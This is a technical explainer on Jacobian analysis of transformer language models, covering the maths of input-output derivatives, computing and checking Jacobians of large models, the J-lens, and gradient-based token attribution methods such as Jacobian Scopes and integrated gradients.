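# Jacobian Analysis of Large Language Models: Finding Recurring Patterns from Input-Output Sensitivity

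## What a Jacobian measures in a language model

The Jacobian of a function is the table of its first derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. A large language model is also a function: it takes text encoded as numbers and returns a score for every word or word-piece that might come next. Researchers compute Jacobians of these models to learn which parts of a prompt a prediction depends on, which outputs an internal state makes more likely, and which changes to that state alter the model's behaviour. The same fairly elementary calculus applies in each case, but the analysis is difficult because the models are large and the derivatives differ from one prompt to the next.

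### From text to scores

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each token with a learned list of numbers, its embedding. It then keeps one vector at each token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector starts as the embedding and each layer adds to it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

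A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, the only mechanism that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a weight for the current position and for each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, passes it through a learned matrix and adds the result to the current position's stream. The second comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), which handles each position by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give formulas for both, which in column-vector form are:

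Attention head at position i: the sum of aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ over all positions j up to i

MLP: W_out g(W_in x)

Here the W's are learned matrices, g is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and the aᵢⱼ are the attention weights. A softmax produces these weights by exponentiating a list of numbers and rescaling them to sum to one. Modern models also normalise the vector before each of the two steps. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

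After the last layer, the model normalises the residual-stream vector at each position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. If we cut the model between any two layers, the later layers receive only the vectors at the cut, so a derivative taken there, at all positions, captures every route to the output. Much of the computation is also linear, because the unembedding and all the W's are fixed matrices. The nonlinearity comes from the softmax in the attention weights, g, and the division in the normalisation step. If those three stayed constant, a single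 matrix (plus a constant) would describe the model for every prompt, and the derivative would be the same at every input.

### The derivative, entry by entry

Suppose a function f turns a vector x with n entries into a vector y with m entries. Its Jacobian at x, written J(x), has m rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, evaluated at x.

Row i of the Jacobian is the gradient of output i with respect to all the inputs, and column j holds the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to input j. In a language model, x might be the embedding of one prompt token, or the residual stream at some middle layer and position. The output y might be the logits, or the final-layer residual stream at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian is zero when y is at an earlier position than x, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The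 input is always a vector because tokens are discrete, so a derivative with respect to them is undefined. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries, the Jacobian from one position at one layer to one position at another has about 16.8 million entries.

The use of the table is to predict the effect of a small change. If Δ is a change to the input, then

f(x + Δ) = f(x) + J(x)Δ + r(Δ).

Dropping the remainder r gives the first-order approximation. For a smooth function, the remainder is second-order, so halving the step reduces it to about a quarter. Its leading part depends on second derivatives, which the Jacobian does not contain, so we can't tell from a single Jacobian how far the approximation stays accurate.

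### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a single residual block with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

y₁ = x₁ + max(0, x₁)²

y₂ = x₂ + max(0, x₁ + x₂)²

The nonlinearity squares positive numbers and sets negative numbers to zero. At the input (1, 1) the output is (2, 5). The first output has derivative 1 + 2x₁ = 3 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂. The second has derivatives 2(x₁ + x₂) = 4 and 1 + 2(x₁ + x₂) = 5. The Jacobian at (1, 1) has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its predictions compare with the true changes as follows.

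| Step from (1, 1) | Predicted change in output | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | (0.03, 0.09) | (0.0301, 0.0904) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 9) | (4, 13) |
| (−2, −2) | (−6, −18) | (−3, −6) |

For the smallest step, the prediction is off by less than half a percent. The step (1, 1) is a hundred times longer than the smallest step, and its remainder, (1, 4), is ten thousand times larger, as expected for a second-order term. On the way to (−1, −1), both hidden units switch off, and the prediction is too large by a factor of two for one output and three for the other.

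To first order, among input steps of the same length, one that raises both inputs equally changes this network's output most. A unit step along x₁ alone changes the output by (3, 4), and a unit step along x₂ alone changes it by (0, 5). Both changes have length 5, so testing the inputs one at a time would not show that combined steps can have larger or smaller effects. A unit step that raises both inputs equally produces a change of length 6.71 along (1, 3), while one that raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount produces a change of length only 2.24 along (3, −1).

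These numbers are the singular values of the matrix. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, which amounts to a list of input directions vᵢ, output directions uᵢ and gains σᵢ such that

J vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ.

The input directions vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions uᵢ. Both are called singular vectors, and the gains σᵢ are called singular values. Each gain is the factor by which the matrix stretches a step along its input direction, and the largest gain is the most the matrix can stretch any step. In the example, the strongest input direction, (1, 1), differs from its output direction, (1, 3). This is usually the case, so a direction that a later layer responds to strongly need not resemble the response.

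### Many layers

A deep network applies one function after another. By the chain rule, its Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of the steps, each taken at the point that the previous step produced. A transformer layer returns its input plus a correction, so the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix I plus the Jacobian of the correction. Writing A₁, A₂ and so on for the corrections' Jacobians, a model with L layers has

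J = (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A₂)(I + A₁).

If we run the small block twice starting from (1, 1), the first pass outputs (2, 5), where the block's Jacobian has rows (5, 0) and (14, 15). Multiplying this matrix by the Jacobian at (1, 1) gives the Jacobian of the two passes together, which has rows (15, 0) and (102, 75). The weights are the same in both passes, but the block's Jacobian is much larger in the second pass because the input is different.

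For two layers, the product (I + A₂)(I + A₁) expands to I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁. The identity term I is the part of a perturbation that passes through the residual stream unchanged. A₁ and A₂ are each layer's response to the original perturbation, and A₂A₁ is the second layer's response to the first layer's output. The number of terms doubles with each added layer, so a model with dozens of layers has at least millions of them, though the product is still a single matrix.

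In a real transformer, each A covers all token positions at once. Attention never carries information to earlier positions, so a perturbation that leaves its position cannot return. The effect of a position on itself is therefore the product of the same-position matrices, and its effect on a later position is a sum over every route through the positions in between.

### Saliency maps and sensitivity norms

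Gradient analysis of this kind was common in computer vision before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) measured which pixels of an image most affected a classifier's score for a given class. They used a first-order approximation of the score near that image and ranked the pixels by the size of their derivatives, taking the largest across the colour channels. These derivatives form one row of a Jacobian and can be computed with one backward pass through the network, the procedure that computes gradients in training. With a colour-segmentation step added, the resulting saliency maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although the network was trained without bounding boxes. Simonyan and colleagues credited a similar earlier technique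 to Baehrens and colleagues (2010). Plain gradient maps were noisy, and *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes later remedies. These include SmoothGrad, which averages the maps over copies of the image with added noise, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

A second line of work measured the overall size of the Jacobian and ignored its directions. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of image classifiers and measured the Frobenius norm of each one's Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), averaged over test images. The square of this norm equals the sum of the squared singular values (50 in the two-input example) and is proportional to the expected squared change in output under small random noise. Among networks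 that fitted their training data perfectly, those with smaller norms tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Training on random labels raised the norm, and data augmentation lowered it. The norm was less dependable for single images. The highest norms mostly belonged to misclassified images, but some misclassified images had norms orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. This makes sense because a softmax output close to certainty barely changes with the input, whether the answer is right or wrong. The networks were all fully connected, and the evidence is correlational. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the relation between sensitivity and test loss to convolutional networks.

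Simonyan and colleagues differentiated raw class scores, while Novak and colleagues differentiated softmax probabilities because the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. The same choice between logits and probabilities arises in language models, and it can change what the model appears to be sensitive to.

### One Jacobian, an average and a spectrum

Studies of language models keep more of the Jacobian than a saliency map or a norm does, and they use the term "Jacobian analysis" for three different objects.

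A Jacobian describes how the model responds to small changes in one context only, meaning one prompt and the token position where we take the derivative. For example, the small network's Jacobian at (1, 1) has gains of 6.71 and 2.24. At (−1, −1), where both hidden units are off, the Jacobian is the identity, so the gain is 1 in every direction.

An average Jacobian is the entry-by-entry mean of the Jacobians from many contexts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for reading off which words an activation tends to make a model say. It averages Jacobians because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general dispositions with how the model uses a concept in that prompt. However, the average may not describe any real context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*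 that "an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements."

The singular spectrum lists the gains of one matrix, either a single Jacobian or an average. It shows whether a few directions dominate or the response spreads over many, but two matrices can have the same spectrum and no direction in common. The spectrum of an average can also differ from the average of the spectra. The mean of the two small Jacobians has rows (2, 0) and (2, 3) and a top gain of 3.81, while the mean of their top gains is 3.85. The difference is small because the two matrices act similarly. If the second were the negative of the first, their mean would be zero, although each would have a top gain of 6.71. Ostrow and colleagues compared the top hundred singular values of individual Jacobians with those of their mean in four open language models, using prompts ranging from Wikipedia to Python code,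 and found that the two could differ greatly.

A recurring pattern is something in these derivatives that reappears across prompts, positions or layers. It can be a direction, such as a singular vector that several layers share. It can be a map, when whole Jacobians from different contexts send the same inputs to roughly the same outputs. It can also be a connection, when the derivative of one internal feature with respect to another keeps its sign and rough size across prompts. Repetition matters because even a random matrix has a largest singular value, so finding a strong direction in one Jacobian shows very little.

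Every layer's Jacobian contains the identity, so two layers can look alike even before training. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) therefore leave out the identity and compare only the corrections. In many trained models, they found that the strongest singular vectors of the corrections lined up across layers and across tokens. Models with the same architecture but untrained weights showed no such alignment between layers, which suggests that the alignment comes from training.

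## Computing the Jacobian of a large model

Computing the Jacobian of the two-input network takes a few lines of algebra. For a model with billions of weights, software computes the derivatives, but someone must first choose which output to differentiate, with respect to which activations, and at which token positions. These choices determine what the derivatives measure and how much memory they require. The complete set of derivatives between two layers would take up hundreds of gigabytes for one short prompt.

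### Choosing the output

The simplest output is the logit of one token. However, a softmax ignores any amount added equally to every logit, so a change that raises a token's logit may leave its probability where it was. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, and so does the log-probability. If z stands for the logits and p for the probabilities, the log-probability of token k has the gradient

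∇log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ = (1 − pₖ)(∇zₖ − ∇z̄),

where ∇z̄ is the average gradient of the other tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities. Because of the factor (1 − pₖ), the gradient at a probability of 99% is only a hundredth of the bracketed difference, even if the prediction depends heavily on one word of the prompt. A logit difference has no such factor. Liu and colleagues offer three targets for attributing a prediction to input tokens: chosen logits, the whole predicted distribution, and the model's confidence.

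Another option is to differentiate the final residual stream and choose the token later. In a model of width 4,096, this gives 4,096 outputs instead of a hundred thousand or more logits, and multiplying the result by a token's unembedding vector gives a direction for that token. The final normalisation lies between the residual stream and the unembedding, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes how to fold its linear parts into the unembedding. The remaining step divides by the residual vector's size, and using the folded vector in place of the true gradient treats that divisor as constant. Some J-lens fits stop at the penultimate layer because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier.

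### Choosing the input and the positions

Derivatives with respect to the token embeddings show which words of the prompt affect the output. Derivatives with respect to a middle layer's residual stream show how that internal state affects the rest of the computation, regardless of what produced it. The Jacobian of one block's output with respect to its input describes that block alone.

Each derivative also has a source position, where we change the input, and a target position, where we read the output. The Jacobian describes how a state affects the prediction at its own token when the two positions are the same, and what attention carries forward when the target is later. Ostrow and colleagues kept these effects apart by always reading one token ahead of the source. They computed 768 matrices per model, from eight positions in each of 96 prompts. For token attribution, we usually fix the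 target at the last position and take every earlier position as a source.

### Rows and columns

Automatic differentiation software can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without ever building the matrix. There are two such products.

A vector-Jacobian product starts from a list of weights u on the outputs and returns Jᵀu, the gradient of the weighted sum of the outputs. Computing it takes one backward pass. If u has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the result is row i of the Jacobian. For the small network at (1, 1), u = (0, 1) gives (4, 5).

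A Jacobian-vector product takes an input step v and returns Jv, the first-order change in the output. Forward-mode differentiation computes it in one pass by carrying the derivative along with the ordinary computation. If v is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, Jv is column j of J. For the small network, v = (1, 0) gives the first column, (3, 4).

Computing a Jacobian with m outputs and n inputs takes m backward passes or n forward passes. The Jacobian of one logit with respect to the embeddings of a 128-token prompt takes one backward pass or 524,288 forward passes. Between two layers the matrix is square, so the counts are equal, and the better choice depends on what else each pass yields. One backward pass from a target gives a row for every earlier layer and source position, while one forward pass from a source gives a column for every later layer and target position.

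A backward pass and a forward product take similar amounts of computation. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a LessWrong post on the engineering of the method, reports that a backward pass through GPT-2 medium needed 0.95 times the arithmetic of a forward pass and 1.3 times the running time. A backward pass in training needs about twice the arithmetic because it also computes gradients for the weights. *JIVE* (2026), a paper on generative sampling, puts a forward product at roughly twice the time of an ordinary forward pass.

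Where forward mode is unavailable, two backward passes can compute Jv instead. The first computes Jᵀu, with u left as a variable. Because Jᵀu is linear in u, the second can then differentiate the dot product of Jᵀu and v with respect to u to get Jv. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses this method. The method requires a plain implementation of attention, since the fused routines that speed up ordinary inference do not support second derivatives.

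Many analyses require only a few vector-Jacobian products. For one concept, *DV-Lens* (2026) takes the dot product of the output and the concept's vector, then runs a single backward pass per prompt. For a family of related concepts, it computes the products for a set of perpendicular vectors that span the family, then uses a small matrix multiplication to get the result for each concept.

### Storage, and summing over positions

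The Jacobian for one pair of positions at width 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, which take up 67 MB at four bytes each. A 128-token prompt has 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 pairs in which the target is not earlier than the source. Storing the entries for all these pairs takes about 554 GB for one prompt, one source layer and one target layer. A thousand such prompts would take 554 TB.

Summing over target positions avoids most of this. If we place the 1 for output coordinate i at every target position in the same backward pass, the gradient at source position t is row i of the sum of its Jacobians to all targets from t onward. After 4,096 passes we have one matrix per source position, 8.6 GB in all. If we average over the source positions as we compute each row, we only need to store 67 MB. *JLence*, a code repository that reimplements the J-lens, computes the total directly by adding one shared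 vector of zeros to the layer at every position and differentiating with respect to that vector. The drawback is that effects of opposite sign at different positions cancel, and we can't tell from the total that they did.

Summing saves memory but still takes one backward pass per output coordinate, although a batch with several copies of the prompt can process several coordinates at once. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) gives the number of passes for a J-lens as the number of prompts times the width, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 prompts at width 4,096. On GPT-2 medium, which has a width of 1,024, the engineering post measured 22.4 seconds per prompt on one modest GPU. Each batched pass took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 milliseconds for every layer it crossed. The earliest layer we want therefore determines how long each pass takes, and the same passes also cover all later layers.

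### Random projections

Random vectors can replace the full sweep when an estimate of the Jacobian J is enough. If the entries of a random vector u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix. One backward pass gives Jᵀu, so u(Jᵀu)ᵀ = uuᵀJ is an unbiased estimate of J. *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation* (2026) starts from the same principle and works out which random matrices give the least variance for a given rank.

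Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. With k Gaussian vectors, the expected squared error, summed over all entries, is (m + 1)/k times the squared Frobenius norm of J. At width 4,096, 32 vectors give an error with a norm about eleven times that of J. Averaging over prompts reduces this error if each prompt gets new vectors. *jspace-lenses*, a set of published J-lens files, includes one for Llama 3.1 8B fitted with 32 projections and 1,000 prompts. If the projections are new for each prompt, that makes 32,000 backward passes, 128 times fewer than the full sweep, and the remaining random error would be about 36% of a typical single-prompt Jacobian's norm. The mean Jacobian can have a much smaller norm than a typical single-prompt one, which would make the relative error larger.

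Summary quantities require far fewer vectors. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) estimates the squared Frobenius norm by averaging the squared length of Jv over random v. If all 4,096 gains were equal, a single vector would estimate it to within about 2%, but the estimate is noisier when a few gains dominate.

We can also estimate the average of JᵀJ, as *RB-LDC* (2026) does for diffusion models, by averaging vvᵀ over the products v = Jᵀu. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the input directions with the largest mean squared effect. Effects that point in opposite directions in different prompts cancel in the average Jacobian but add up in the average of JᵀJ.

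### Power iteration

If we want only the strongest directions, power iteration finds them from products alone:

1. Start with a random input vector v of length 1.
2. Compute w = Jv with a forward product. The length of w is the current estimate of the largest gain.
3. Compute Jᵀw with a backward product.
4. Rescale the result to length 1, call it v, and return to step 2 until v stops changing.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which scales the component along each singular vector by the square of its gain, so the strongest component outgrows the others. For the small network, starting from v = (1, 0), the forward product Jv is (3, 4), whose length gives a first gain estimate of 5. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives (25, 20), which rescales to v = (0.78, 0.62) and gives a gain of 6.67. The next round gives v = (0.716, 0.698) and a gain of 6.708, which matches the true gain to three decimal places. The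 squared gains are 45 and 5, so the weaker component shrinks ninefold per round relative to the stronger one. If the second gain were 95% of the first, a tenfold reduction would take about 22 rounds.

Block power iteration finds several directions at once. It applies the same steps to k vectors and makes them perpendicular after each round, since otherwise they would all converge on the strongest direction. If the gain drops clearly after the k-th direction, the vectors soon span the right space, and a small singular value decomposition within that space then separates the individual directions. A few extra vectors help when the gains are close together. Finding twelve directions in five rounds takes 60 forward and 60 backward products, compared with 4,096 backward products for the full matrix. *JIVE* uses this method, with finite differences for the forward products, as does later work on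 steering language models. The method saves less computation for an average Jacobian, since every round must go through all the prompts.

The method does not determine the sign of each direction, because if v is a singular vector, so is −v. Steps along v and −v have equal and opposite effects to first order, but large steps along the two can change the model's behaviour quite differently.

### Stopping gradients

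Differentiation software can also treat any intermediate quantity as a constant. This doesn't change the model's output, but the derivative then omits every path through that quantity, so it measures the output's sensitivity to the input with that quantity held fixed.

| Held constant | Question the derivative answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How does the output change if we nudge this activation and rerun the model? |
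| Attention weights | How does it change if every head keeps reading the same positions in the same proportions? |
| Normalisation divisors | How does it change if every layer keeps its original rescaling factor? |
| MLP gates | How does it change if every hidden unit stays open to the same degree? |

An attention head at position i outputs Σₖ aᵢₖW_OV xₖ, and its full derivative with respect to xⱼ has two parts:

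aᵢⱼW_OV + Σₖ (W_OV xₖ)(∂aᵢₖ/∂xⱼ).

The first part is what the head copies from position j, and the second is the change in the head's attention weights. Holding those weights constant keeps only the first part, so it misses any token that matters mainly because it directs attention to other positions.

The discrepancy is larger for normalisation. Ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the full derivative along the vector is zero. If the divisor is held constant, the derivative implies that the normalised vector would double too.

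The small network also has gates, because its nonlinearity max(0, s)² is the product of a gate, max(0, s), and the value s. If we hold the gates constant at (1, 1), the Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (2, 3) instead of the full Jacobian's (3, 0) and (4, 5). For the step (0.01, 0.01), it predicts a change of (0.02, 0.05), well below the actual change of (0.0301, 0.0904). However, multiplying it by the input (1, 1) gives exactly the network's output, (2, 5). Some methods use this property to rewrite a whole prediction as a linear map.

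### Checking the computation

The standard test of a Jacobian-vector product compares it with a finite difference, [f(x + εv) − f(x − εv)] / 2ε. Curvature distorts the finite difference if ε is too large, and rounding error dominates if ε is too small, because the two outputs are then nearly equal. On the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, *JLence* found an error of 0.5% at ε = 0.1, 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic. This model needed the largest step because its activations were large, although 0.01 worked for smaller models. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post on a failed replication with GPT-2, used 64-bit arithmetic for the test and reached a maximum relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. A Jacobian computed with stopped gradients should fail this test unless the perturbed runs hold the same quantities constant.

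Code can correctly compute the derivative of the wrong quantity and still give plausible numbers. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of files with notes on how they were made, describes four wrong attempts that did this. In one, the code recorded the input of a block where the reference code records its output. The result matched a published lens at a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the difference could be mistaken for sampling noise. Testing cases with known answers can reveal some of these mistakes. When the source and target are the same layer, the Jacobian must be exactly the identity at the same position and zero between different positions. The derivative of an earlier position with respect to a later one must also be zero.

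Software can return a Jacobian of zeros without raising an error. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. One of them, Huginn, turned off gradient tracking for every repetition when the caller gave the number of steps in the usual form, so every Jacobian through the loop was zero. Huginn also starts each run from a random state, so an average taken without a fixed seed would mix different computations.

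Even when the derivatives are correct, a few positions can dominate the average and make it misleading. The first tokens of a prompt often attract a large share of attention and can have unusually large activations, so many fits skip the first 16 positions. In the GPT-2 replication, the average rank of the correct next token in the early layers fell from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no meaningful gain from excluding the first several tokens. The effect appears to depend on the model, and refitting with a different cutoff is an easy way to check. The last position can also distort the average. It has no later targets, so it contributes only its effect on itself, which is close to the identity.

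Finally, the average must be taken over enough prompts to converge. In the engineering post on GPT-2 medium, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. Layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so by that rule it would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

Fitting code often reports how far the running mean moved at the end of the fit. Wang and Reid give final shifts of at most 0.016 for Huginn after 1,000 prompts. For a laptop fit of a small DeepSeek model in another collection, *jspace-lenses*, the reported shift is about 0.05 after 40 prompts. These shifts can understate the error of the mean. One more prompt moves a mean of n prompts by about 1/n of that prompt's deviation, while the error of the mean is about 1/√n of a typical deviation. If the reported shift is per prompt, the error is larger than the shift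 by a factor of about √n, which is about 6 for 40 prompts and 32 for 1,000.

We can measure the noise directly by fitting two Jacobians on separate halves of the prompts. If the halves are independent, the error in the mean of the two Jacobians is about half the difference between them. As with comparisons between layers, we should subtract the identity before comparing them. In the Olmo files, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of an untrained model and the fully trained one was 0.509 before subtracting the identity and 0.008 after.

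## Finding which input tokens drive a prediction

Token attribution gives each token in the prompt a score for its influence on a prediction. Jₜ is the Jacobian from the embedding of token t to the final residual stream. Choosing a direction v in the output reduces Jₜ to a single gradient, gₜ = Jₜᵀv. A rule then turns the entries of gₜ into a score, and different rules can rank the same tokens differently.

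### Turning a gradient into a score

Suppose a token has the embedding x = (4, 3), and the gradient of the output with respect to it is g = (3, −4). Four common scores give this token four different values.

| Score | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of g | 5 | Largest first-order change in the output per unit step in any direction |
| g · x | 0 | Predicted drop in the output if we set the embedding to zero |
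| g · (x − x′), with x′ = (1, 7) | 25 | Predicted drop if we swap in a token with embedding x′ |
| Length of (g₁x₁, g₂x₂) | 17.0 | Matches no particular change to the input |

To first order, deleting this token has no effect, while swapping it for x′ lowers the output by 25. The two lengths have no sign, so they can't show whether a token supports a prediction or counts against it. The last score also depends on the coordinate system. Unlike the other three, it would change if we rotated the embedding space and adjusted the weights to match.

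### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues use the length of Jₜᵀv as their score and offer three choices of v. They write y for the final hidden state after the last normalisation, W for the unembedding, z = Wy for the logits and p for the probabilities.

**Semantic Scope** measures influence on one chosen token. It sets v to that token's row of the unembedding, w, so the score is

‖wᵀJₜ‖,

which is the length of the gradient of the token's logit. This is essentially a saliency map for text.

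**Fisher Scope** measures influence on the whole predicted distribution. A standard measure of how far a distribution has moved is the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Because zero is its minimum, its gradient at the original prompt is zero for every token. The leading term is therefore second-order. For a small change δ to the embedding,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJₜᵀF Jₜδ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

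F is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors uᵢ are directions in the hidden state, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly a step along uᵢ changes the distribution. The divergence, averaged over random directions for δ, is proportional to the sum of λᵢ‖uᵢᵀJₜ‖². Fisher Scope uses only u₁, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the score is ‖u₁ᵀJₜ‖.

If two candidate tokens a and b share nearly all the probability, F is approximately pₐp_b(wₐ − w_b)(wₐ − w_b)ᵀ. Then u₁ points along wₐ − w_b, and Fisher Scope ranks input tokens by their effect on the logit difference between the two candidates. With more candidates, one direction captures less of F. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, u₁ accounted for about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues on average, and the top ten directions for about 65%. Still, using 256 directions barely improved results on the deletion tests described below.

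**Temperature Scope** measures influence on the model's confidence. It sets v to ŷ = y/‖y‖, which gives ‖ŷᵀJₜ‖, the length of the gradient of ‖y‖. Since z = ‖y‖Wŷ, a longer y with the same direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor and sharpens the distribution. Writing β for ‖y‖ and V for the variance of the entries of Wŷ under p, the entropy H changes at the rate

dH/dβ = −βV.

For numerical forecasts with a bell-shaped distribution, the variance of the forecast is also inversely proportional to β.

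Both relations assume that the direction of y is fixed, but changing a real token also changes that direction, which can alter the confidence without altering β. The last normalisation gives every vector the same root mean square before multiplying its entries by learned scale factors. Temperature Scope relies on those factors being unequal, because if they were all equal, β would be constant and every token would score zero.

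### What the Scopes highlight

Liu and colleagues' examples come from LLaMA-3.2 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. Semantic Scope traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and "conservative" to "the South". With an instruction resembling a system prompt, it traced "truthful" mainly to "deceive" and "nice" to "argue". The scores have no sign, so they show that the logit for "truthful" is sensitive to "deceive", but not whether "deceive" raised or lowered it.

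In a translation of Dante, Fisher Scope linked "world" to "mondo", its literal counterpart. Where the Italian had no word-for-word equivalent, the influence spread over several source words and the model's prediction was much less certain.

Temperature Scope produced its clearest patterns on sequences of two-digit numbers. When the model continued a chaotic series, the most influential stretches resembled the values just before the cutoff. Liu and colleagues say this supports an earlier conjecture that language models forecast by finding a similar stretch and copying what came next. On random walks, recent values mattered most, with irregular peaks. One walk dropped suddenly near position 100 and again near the cutoff at 360, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model treated this coincidence as a pattern. These are individual examples, and altering the matching stretches to see whether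 the forecast changes would be a direct test. Some of the influence of early tokens may also come from attention sinks, which are positions that attract attention regardless of their content.

### Saturation

An input can contribute a lot to the output even where the derivative is small. For example, the function f(x) = tanh(3x) rises steeply near zero and then levels off close to 1. At x = 1, its derivative is 3(1 − tanh² 3), or about 0.03, but setting x to zero changes the output by tanh 3, or about 0.995.

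The derivative can also overstate an input's contribution. At x = 0.01 the derivative is almost 3, but setting x to zero changes the output by only 0.03. The derivative here is about a hundred times larger than at x = 1, so ranking by derivative would put this input higher, although its contribution is 33 times smaller.

Transformers saturate in several places. For instance, the derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its score before the softmax is a(1 − a). If a head puts 99% of its attention on one token, this derivative is only about 0.01, even though removing the token would shift all of that attention to other tokens.

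### Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the embedding by its derivative and adds up the products:

score = x · ∇f(x).

Gradient times input accounts for how much of an input is present, which the plain gradient does not. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare it to multiplying each coefficient of a linear model by the value of its feature. In the tanh example, it correctly gives 0.03 at x = 0.01, but it also gives 0.03 at x = 1. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that both methods can assign zero to an important feature where the function is flat. Gradient times input can also score features inside a model.

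*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Averaging derivatives over noisy inputs was meant to smooth out fluctuations over tiny distances. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists saturation as a second target. Whether averaging helps with saturation depends on the amount of noise. For tanh(3x) at x = 1, the average derivative is only 0.035 with σ = 0.1, but 0.31 with σ = 0.5, because some samples then reach the steep part of the curve. For text, more noise also moves the embeddings further from those of any real token.

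Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced to deal with saturation, adds up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the tanh example with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives exactly tanh 3. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method can also give credit to redundant inputs. For the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs equal to 1, both derivatives are zero and deleting either input alone changes nothing, but integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5.

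Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁. Shapley values average over the two orders in which we could add the inputs, and assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others found counterexamples and gives corrected conditions.

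The integral also has to be approximated, typically with 20 to 300 gradients. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) points out that saturation can affect the path, since many of the samples may fall where the function is flat. Liu and colleagues used 20 points, each at the end of its interval. On tanh(3x), that rule gives 0.92 instead of the correct 0.995.

The path is a more serious problem for language models. A common baseline for text is a zero vector at every position, so points near the start of the path don't correspond to any sentence. Liu and colleagues found that gradients near the start were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, and that further along the path, words such as "and" often had the highest scores. Normalisation probably contributes to the large gradients, because the derivative of the normalised vector is inversely proportional to the embedding's length.

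### Replacing a token is a large step

A real prompt cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) defines the smallest change to a token as replacing it with the vocabulary item whose embedding points in the most similar direction. No text input gives the model an embedding partway between the original token's and its replacement's.

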